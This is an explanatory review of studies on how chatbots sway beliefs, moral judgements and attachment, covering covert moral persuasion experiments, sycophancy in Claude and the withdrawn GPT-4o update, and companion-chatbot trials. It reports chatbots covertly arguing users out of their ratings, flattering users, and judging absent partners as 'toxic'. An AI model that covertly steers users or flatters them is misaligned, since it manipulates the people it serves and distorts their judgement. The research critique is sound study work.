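The covert group read only a few remarks about UBI in eight weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when someone repeatedly discusses the same subject with a chatbot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports on a month of repeated conversations about whether news was true. Participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week, with most of the rise in the first two weeks. Their independent reasoning in the conversations didn't measurably improve. They may have agreed more because they were deferring to the AI or because they had learned that it was usually right.

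*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer series of conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same chatbot about climate change, health misinformation or mathematics anxiety, keeping to one subject throughout and writing ten messages per session. After every session, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

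Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these ratings in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and found that people who started out highly convinced mostly stayed that way. Reports of a changed opinion varied much more. After one conversation, a participant in the dataset gave 100 for conviction and 50 for change of opinion. Trust in AI was the best predictor of how much change people reported.

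The title claims more than the study can show. The researchers told the chatbots to point out fallacies in the person's opening argument and not to let her change the subject, but didn't tell them to argue for a particular side. A participant who began with a sound view of climate change had no reason to abandon it. The study also had no comparison group without these conversations, and the first rating of conviction came after the first session, so any change during that session would have gone unrecorded. People who trust AI may just be more willing to credit it with changing their minds.

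The sample is also selective. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who found the chatbot irritating or unconvincing may have been among the first to leave. Participants who stayed and had been assigned the topic of mathematics anxiety spent forty messages on it, but no rating scale measured whether mathematics now made them less anxious.

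## Moral judgements in the laboratory and in real conversations

People can change their minds about a basic income without changing their values, for instance after learning what it would cost. Moral judgements are closer to values, because someone who thinks it wrong for a manager to promote a relative probably cares about fairness in other situations too. Two studies from early 2026 looked for chatbots' influence on such judgements, one in a laboratory in Hong Kong and the other in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude.

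### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each went through eight rounds, which each began with a one-sentence scenario, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the act was, from 1 to 9, and 8 seconds to rate how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the same scenario again.

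In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change her rating. In the four control rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

The persuasive chatbot ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. It received the participant's first rating and argued in the opposite direction. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, the midpoint, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions were to work mainly through questions and never to reveal its aim. To make a participant stricter, it might ask about foreseeable harm or irreversible consequences. To make her more lenient, it might ask about the wrongdoer's motives or whether he could put things right.

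| Average immorality rating (1 to 9) | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control rounds | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who returned and had completed all three kinds of round. The immediate shift towards strictness was 1.25 points, about three times as large as the shift towards leniency. On average, ratings stayed on their original side of the midpoint, so participants who had thought an act fairly bad still thought so after the chatbot made excuses for it.

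Participants' views on punishment changed less. When the chatbot argued for leniency, they did not clearly want a milder punishment at either later rating. When it argued for strictness, their punishment ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, and only the final rating was clearly higher than the first. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions were about immorality, and that psychologists treat the wish to punish as a separate response. Even so, if people had really come to see an act as less wrong, at least some should have wanted to punish it less.

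### Regression to the mean

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them a second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. A rating reflects a settled opinion but also accidents, such as a bad mood or a scenario misread in 13 seconds. A set of very high ratings will include some that an accident pushed up, and the same accident probably won't happen again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a school gave an AI tutor only to the pupils with the lowest scores for enjoying mathematics, some of them would have scored low because they were having a bad day, so the group's average would rise whether or not the tutor was any good.

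A simple formula gives the size of the drift:

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Here r is the correlation between first and second ratings. Suppose the average rating is 5.5, roughly where the control ratings began, and r is 0.8. Without any persuasion, a group of ratings that starts at 7.49 should then fall to 7.09, and one that starts at 3.19 should rise to 3.65. The ratings that the chatbot tried to lower actually fell to 7.10. With these assumed values, regression to the mean could produce the whole shift towards leniency and about a third of the shift towards strictness.

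Regression to the mean is hard to rule out, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where regression would also move them. The steady control average doesn't rule it out either, because high ratings may have fallen while low ones rose, and these changes would cancel out in the average.

Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group changed clearly over the five-minute conversation, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued about did. This addresses the problem well for the immediate effect. People probably remember a number they gave five minutes ago, so their ratings have little room to drift. The evidence is stronger for strictness (p = 0.008) than for leniency (p = 0.045).

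The same check undermines the claim that the change lasted. Between the second rating and the follow-up, the high control ratings fell significantly, although nobody had discussed those scenarios. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not clearly fall any further. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting persuasion, but the same pattern would appear if the chatbot had only brought forward a drop that would have happened anyway, with both sets of ratings ending up in the same place. The paper doesn't report how the whole change from the first rating to the last compares with the change in control ratings that started equally high or low, which would help tell these explanations apart.

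It does report that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, which seems to be a mistake. The paper gives an effect size of 1.576 for the immediate move towards strictness, with a p-value of 0.001. In 26 people, an effect that large would have a p-value far below one in a million. The numbers make sense if 1.576 is the standard deviation of the changes, which someone has copied into the text as the effect size. Dividing the average change by that spread gives much smaller effects, and these match the reported p-values:

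| | Effect size in the paper | Effect size recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness, straight after | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Strictness, two weeks later | 2.27 | 0.65 |
| Leniency, straight after | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Leniency, two weeks later | 1.04 | 0.51 |

The recalculated effects are still sizeable, but they shrink slightly with time. Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI persuasion may outlast ordinary social influence, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. Their experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't support that comparison.

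Randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for strictness or leniency would have solved most of these problems. It would then have argued for even more harshness in response to half of the harsh ratings. Regression to the mean would have affected both directions equally, so any difference between them would have been due to the arguments. A control chatbot that discussed the scenario without taking sides would also have helped, since five minutes of thought may soften a snap judgement whatever the chatbot says.

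### Whether anyone's values changed

Participants liked the persuasive chatbot and the control chatbot about equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but these ratings are weak evidence for that. Participants could have noticed that the chatbot kept making excuses for the manager and liked it anyway. It is also unclear what they meant by rating a chat about cats and dogs as convincing. The simplest test would have been to ask them at the end whether either chatbot had tried to change their minds, and in which direction.

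The title refers to changes in "human moral values", but the participants rated particular acts. A single judgement can change while the value behind it stays the same. Suppose a participant gives an 8 to the manager who promoted his relative, then lowers her rating to 6 after the chatbot asks whether the owner might have pressured him. She may care about fairness as much as before and have changed only her guess about what happened, because a one-sentence scenario leaves out so much.

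To find out whether she cared less about fairness, researchers could show her new cases that involve the same principle, such as a judge who hears a friend's case or a teammate who passes only to his friends. Both were among the eight scenarios, but Teng and colleagues didn't report whether a conversation about one case changed people's ratings of another. They could also have given participants a real decision in which being fair meant giving something up. The experiment does show fairly convincingly that a short conversation can change how wrong a particular act seems a few minutes later.

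### A million and a half conversations

Nobody in the Hong Kong experiment had asked for moral advice, but many users of commercial chatbots ask for it about people they know. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than the researchers read and classified the conversations.

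They looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone less in charge of her own life, and illustrated them with the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

| Kind of distortion | What goes wrong | In the forest example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Her beliefs about the world become inaccurate | She comes to think the forest is poor scrubland, when endangered species live there |
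| Value judgement | Her judgement of what matters is no longer true to her own values | She knows what lives there, but comes under pressure to put economic needs first |
| Action | What she does conflicts with her values | She wants to save the forest, but sends an AI-written comment that misstates her position |

The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion. They judged that a user's view of reality could be distorted if Claude confirmed or invented false beliefs, and that value judgements and actions could be distorted if the user handed over moral verdicts or personal decisions to Claude. They graded the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

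Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential of the other two kinds was even rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

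In the severe cases involving value judgements, people typically asked again and again whether they or someone else was in the wrong. Claude confidently judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them. In some conversations it assigned each person a percentage of the blame. Users rarely disagreed. In the severe cases involving actions, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, sometimes with instructions about how many hours to wait before sending them.

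This potential may not lead to harm, however. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a patient's dependence on her doctor, who controls her medicines and much of what she knows about her illness. The doctor could abuse that position, but usually doesn't. Likewise, someone who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulating her may get a sensible answer that fits her own values, or may ignore a bad one. The study also doesn't compare these conversations with what people would have done without Claude. The woman in this example might have asked a friend who condemned her boyfriend just as quickly.

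The researchers then looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They found no case in this sample in which someone's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted.

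That last result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers could recognise such a case only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed regret or resentment. Someone who had fully adopted Claude's view of her partner would have nothing to regret, so this method is less likely to detect more complete changes. The classification was also rough. The AI's grades were within one level of human graders' over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing.

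Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. The share was well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because the researchers identified many of these cases by the users' regret.

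These ratings matter because training on users' approval can make conversations like these more common, though it doesn't necessarily do so. In a separate test, the researchers had a Claude model write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to get it to take over the user's judgement. They then used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose among them. The replies it chose were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as replies picked at random.

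### Flattery and the withdrawn ChatGPT update

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude distorted reality most often through sycophancy. Claude emphatically agreed with a belief the user already had, and the user then built on that agreement. Claude rarely made things up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests a quick test for sycophancy, which is to ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer or, separately, whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree either way.

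The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company accidentally making a chatbot more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it had supported outright delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

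Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

OpenAI thought the new reward for thumbs-up ratings and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to hold a model back.

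This account fits the ratings Sharma and colleagues found. In both cases, users approved of replies that may have been bad for them. A trial with real users can't detect this problem if it measures only whether they liked the result.

### How flattering advice affects a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such replies affect people's judgement. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post chosen, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

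In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot supported what a randomly chosen half of them had done and disapproved of what the rest had done. Afterwards, the people it had supported rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

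The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. They felt between 1.5 and 2 points more in the right if the reply supported them. It made no clear difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether the researchers said it came from an AI or a person. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

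These experiments can't show whether the flattery or the criticism caused the gap of 1.04 points. One chatbot approved and the other disapproved, so praise may have made people more self-righteous, criticism may have made them humbler, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, and used a second AI call to remove any remaining praise from its replies. In one of their studies, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Some of the effect that Cheng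 and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism. But the two teams asked different questions, and someone could feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations about their personal lives. The conversations covered topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people more certain of their views or less humble about what they knew. But people were more inclined to follow its advice, which was more self-centred. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people afterwards, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral chatbot. A chatbot could therefore affect how people treat their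 friends without changing any moral opinion that a questionnaire would detect.

### When sycophantic advice still helps

Someone who knows that a chatbot flatters people can allow for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she was in the wrong, and the chatbot tells her she did nothing wrong. In the Reddit test, the models cleared 51% of people whom readers had found at fault. Assume, as an invented figure, that they clear 90% of people who really did nothing wrong. Her chance of being in the right is then

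0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) ≈ 64%

The reply should make her a little more confident. If she wrongly believed that the chatbot cleared only 10% of the guilty, the same calculation would make her 90% confident, and she might never apologise.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that ordinary chatbots can improve decisions despite their flattery. They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

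The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those in a control group, who made the same decisions without a chatbot. Because of this control group, regression to the mean can't explain the result, as it might explain part of the Hong Kong results. The effect was similar in moral and non-moral tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

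The most likely reason is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. On questions with a correct answer, it made them slightly more accurate. The extra-sycophantic version brought people's views together less, but it didn't clearly push them apart compared with no chat.

Political opinions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models did not change attitudes, but openly flattering or openly critical models sometimes did.

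A flattering chatbot probably gives worse advice about quarrels than about investments. It has a lot of information about shares, so it can correct a beginner even while praising her. When she describes an argument with her sister, it has only her account, so it has few facts to offset its tendency to agree. A mathematics tutor is better placed because it can usually check a proof itself. But if it praises a faulty proof to keep the pupil happy, she may enjoy the session and learn to care a little less about whether her proofs are right.

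### Whether people want to be flattered

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much flattery people want. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Most of them said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

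These findings fit together if ordinary chatbots already flatter people about as much as people want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this explanation. Participants rated their satisfaction with an objective chatbot 0.64 points lower, out of five, than with an ordinary one, and felt less respected by it. But two more sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. If so, a company would lose approval by making its chatbot more honest but gain none by making it more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

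Companies can reduce sycophancy if they are willing to train against it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an AI classifier to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The classifier found it in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back against its advice, which they did most often in conversations about relationships.

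Anthropic then built training examples around the ways people push back. To test the result, it gave newer models the beginnings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also did better on other subjects. Other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new examples. It also couldn't tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, and it suggests interviewing people some time after they ask for advice.

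## A month with a chatbot that seeks friendship

Even without agreeing with people, a chatbot can win them over by making jokes, asking how a job interview went, or claiming to have had a rough morning too. Developers can train chatbots to do more or less of this, which may affect whether users enjoy the company, come to depend on it or tire of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's friendliness in small steps and followed people who talked to it for a month.

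### Turning friendliness up and down

The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it picks the next word. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activity at one layer while the model runs:

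new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector

For simplicity, suppose the activity is three numbers, (2, 5, 1), and the vector is (1, −1, 0). Setting λ to 0.5 changes the activity to (2.5, 4.5, 1), and setting it to −1 changes it to (1, 6, 1). The size of λ determines how far the activity moves along the vector, and its sign determines which way.

Kirk and colleagues trained a vector for friendliness on nearly 16,000 examples that paired a friendly reply with a cold, formal one. They adjusted it so that adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They made five versions of the chatbot, with λ running from −1 to +1, where 0 was ordinary Llama. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, described experiences it couldn't have had and took an interest in the user.

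A system prompt can also make a chatbot friendly, but users can easily undo it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the prompted chatbots' friendliness changed by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered chatbot's changed by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector also made Llama more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. The trial used somewhat less extreme settings, but some participants may still have been responding to flattery as well as friendliness.

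The main trial began with 2,028 adults who resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked with one randomly assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a final survey about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to a month or a single session, so comparing these two groups is less reliable than comparing the friendly and cold versions.

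### How liking and wanting came apart

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may keep checking her phone after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt when each week's conversations ended. They also asked people before and after the month how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future.

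| Measure (0 to 100) | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference (0.2 points) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher |
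| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points higher |

These are averages, and some of the differences changed a lot during the month. After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. The friendly chatbot's novelty seems to have worn off, as a mathematics platform's may have done for a class of third-graders, but people also came to find a chatbot that made no effort to befriend them more engaging.

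Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with friendlier versions. Meanwhile, people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it each week. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships, but there the attachment deepens because the relationship brings real benefits.

The rise in sadness is weaker evidence than the 6-point difference between versions. Participants rated the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were finished for good. People may then have been rating their sadness about the conversations ending permanently, rather than just for the week. Some may also have been sorry that an enjoyable, paid study was ending. But the study ended for everyone, so this can't easily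 explain why people with a friendly chatbot were sadder than people with a cold one.

The result for future companionship is more reliable because the researchers adjusted for the answers people gave before the trial. In the other group, a single session with a friendly version of the chatbot had no clear effect on people's answers to this question a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that for 23% of participants, liking fell during the month while wanting rose, which they describe as a signal of dependency. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with friendly versions of the chatbot than with cold ones, or one extra person in every 23. The difference was one extra person in every 11 between people who discussed personal matters with a friendly chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one. "Dependency" seems too strong a word, because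 the classification used only the direction of each person's trend. It therefore included people whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly.

At the end, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers, and they could either leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Some companion apps use this moment to keep people talking, but the researchers used the choice to test attachment. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The friendly versions did not get clearly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

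### Moderate warmth, and what a month of it did

Ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, attachment to it and interest in future companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine that displays too much emotion or claims a life story makes people uneasy, much as a nearly human robot face can.

The researchers also had an AI model grade the friendliness of 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Friendliness rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model of 2025 was about as friendly as Llama with λ at 0.28, which is more than halfway to the level that people in the trial found most appealing.

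People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly version than a cold one, but this advantage also shrank over the month and didn't extend to their health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between friendly and cold versions was 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to +0.05). On a measure of loneliness and social contact, it was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to +0.10). These narrow intervals rule out more than a small benefit from friendliness.

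These results don't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because everyone in the main trial had a chatbot. The nearest comparison is with people who had a single session. After a month of personal conversations, people's emotional health was about the same as that of the single-session group (a difference of 0.01 SD). After a month of debating policy, it was 0.09 SD better, but the printed interval, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on this figure, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. In the randomised comparison, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. Discussing one's problems every day may keep them in mind, or debating policy may distract from them. The difference is too small to worry any one user, but it is surprising because people discussing personal matters had found the first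 conversation more engaging.

After the month, people with a friendly version also rated AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem. Their belief that AI really has experiences was 4.9 points higher, though most still didn't believe it. The assigned topics were personal problems and policy, so the chatbot's manner probably changed their views, rather than any argument.

### What first impressions teach a model

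Developers usually collect people's preferences after a single reply or a short conversation, when friendliness appeals most. Kirk and colleagues warn that these early preferences overstate how much people will value friendliness later. In the earlier example of preference training, with β at 2, a reward 1 point higher raised a reply's probability from 50% to 88%. Suppose first impressions give a friendly reply that 1-point lead over a formal one. In the trial, the friendly versions' lead in engagingness shrank by 62%. If the reward lead shrank by as much, to 0.38 points, training on the opinions of people who had used the chatbot for a month would raise the probability to only 68%.

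Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, also warns about training on short-term preferences. Developers could avoid the problem by asking people for ratings after several weeks of use, but this would be slow and expensive. A cheaper option might be to ask people how helpful a reply was instead of which reply they prefer. In the trial, friendliness had no clear effect on ratings of helpfulness, either at the start or later.

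A school that chose between two mathematics tutors after one trial lesson could make the same mistake. The pupils would probably prefer the chattier tutor at first, but a month later they might have almost no preference.

### Whether people find companions hard to give up

Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with cold ones, so their results don't show how using a companion chatbot compares with other things people do on their phones. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not clearly differ in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

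Four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up said they had kept playing after the study, but only 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. By this measure, Replika was much less habit-forming than the games. This doesn't contradict the other trial, because a friendly chatbot may leave people wanting more AI companionship than a cold one does and still be less tempting than Wordle, which is designed to encourage daily play.

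The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company than the players after one and two weeks (about 1.9 out of 5, compared with 1.5), but the difference was gone by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people. But the questions were only about whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so some may have been thinking of the chatbot.

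*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, that measured dependence directly. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged a low 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

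Fang and colleagues didn't randomise how long people chatted, so their results don't establish that heavy use is harmful. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and one averaged nearly 28. Someone whose month was going badly might have talked to ChatGPT more because she was lonely. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that can't account for what happened to her afterwards.

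After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot, those with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. But the voices also increased use, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Because the treatment itself changed use, a comparison that adjusts for use is no longer purely randomised. The differences in loneliness were tiny in any case, at 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale.

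### Why chatbots relieve loneliness in some studies and not in others

In the most encouraging experiments, researchers questioned people within minutes of a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and measured their loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What people did for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
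|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to a stranger online | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Did nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as the stranger. The researchers also say it did better than YouTube, but the evidence for that is weak. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each, and the fall after watching YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance.

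A later experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it had 1,381 participants and compared chatbots built on the same model, GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion and by 2.1 after one with a formal assistant. It hardly changed after 15 minutes with a chatbot that could only convert units, do simple sums and correct grammar. People felt far more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 points compared with 25), which may be why it helped. The companion was also the only one of the three that could hold a friendly conversation, so some of the benefit may have come from spending the time more enjoyably.

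These results can seem to conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues, who found that friendliness made no difference to social health. The most likely explanation is that the relief is short-lived. When De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a companion every day for a week, loneliness was about 6 points lower after each session than before it, but the relief didn't build up from one day to the next. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), describes the benefit as acute rather than durable.

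A chatbot's apparent benefit also depends on what it is compared with. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) studied 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, each student texted daily with a caring chatbot called Sam, texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. According to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), published by the University of British Columbia, where Li did the research, students were in a better mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but over the two weeks Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

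Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that students also needed to give support, and were more likely to respond in kind to a person. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have favoured the human partners. But a fellow student can also become a friend to have lunch with, which is an advantage of people over chatbots rather than a flaw in the experiment.

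Chatbots tend to look better when the comparison group does nothing. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which students with a wellness companion app became less lonely and felt closer to their university than students without it. Such a trial can't separate the effect of companionship from the effect of any pleasant daily routine. The Replika trial controlled for this by giving the other group word games. But with about 77 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

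Results may also depend on who takes part. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that the effects of companion chatbots vary with people's age, attachment style and patterns of use. In the ChatGPT trial, 72% of participants had never used one. First-year students are often lonely but surrounded by possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the Sam study's senior author, told UBC that companions could be more valuable to isolated older people.

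People who already have an AI companion may also respond differently from newcomers. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 such people talk weekly with a generic chatbot. By the third week, their views of the chatbot had begun to converge with their views of their own companions. A trial that recruits only newcomers could therefore miss how readily regular users form a new attachment.

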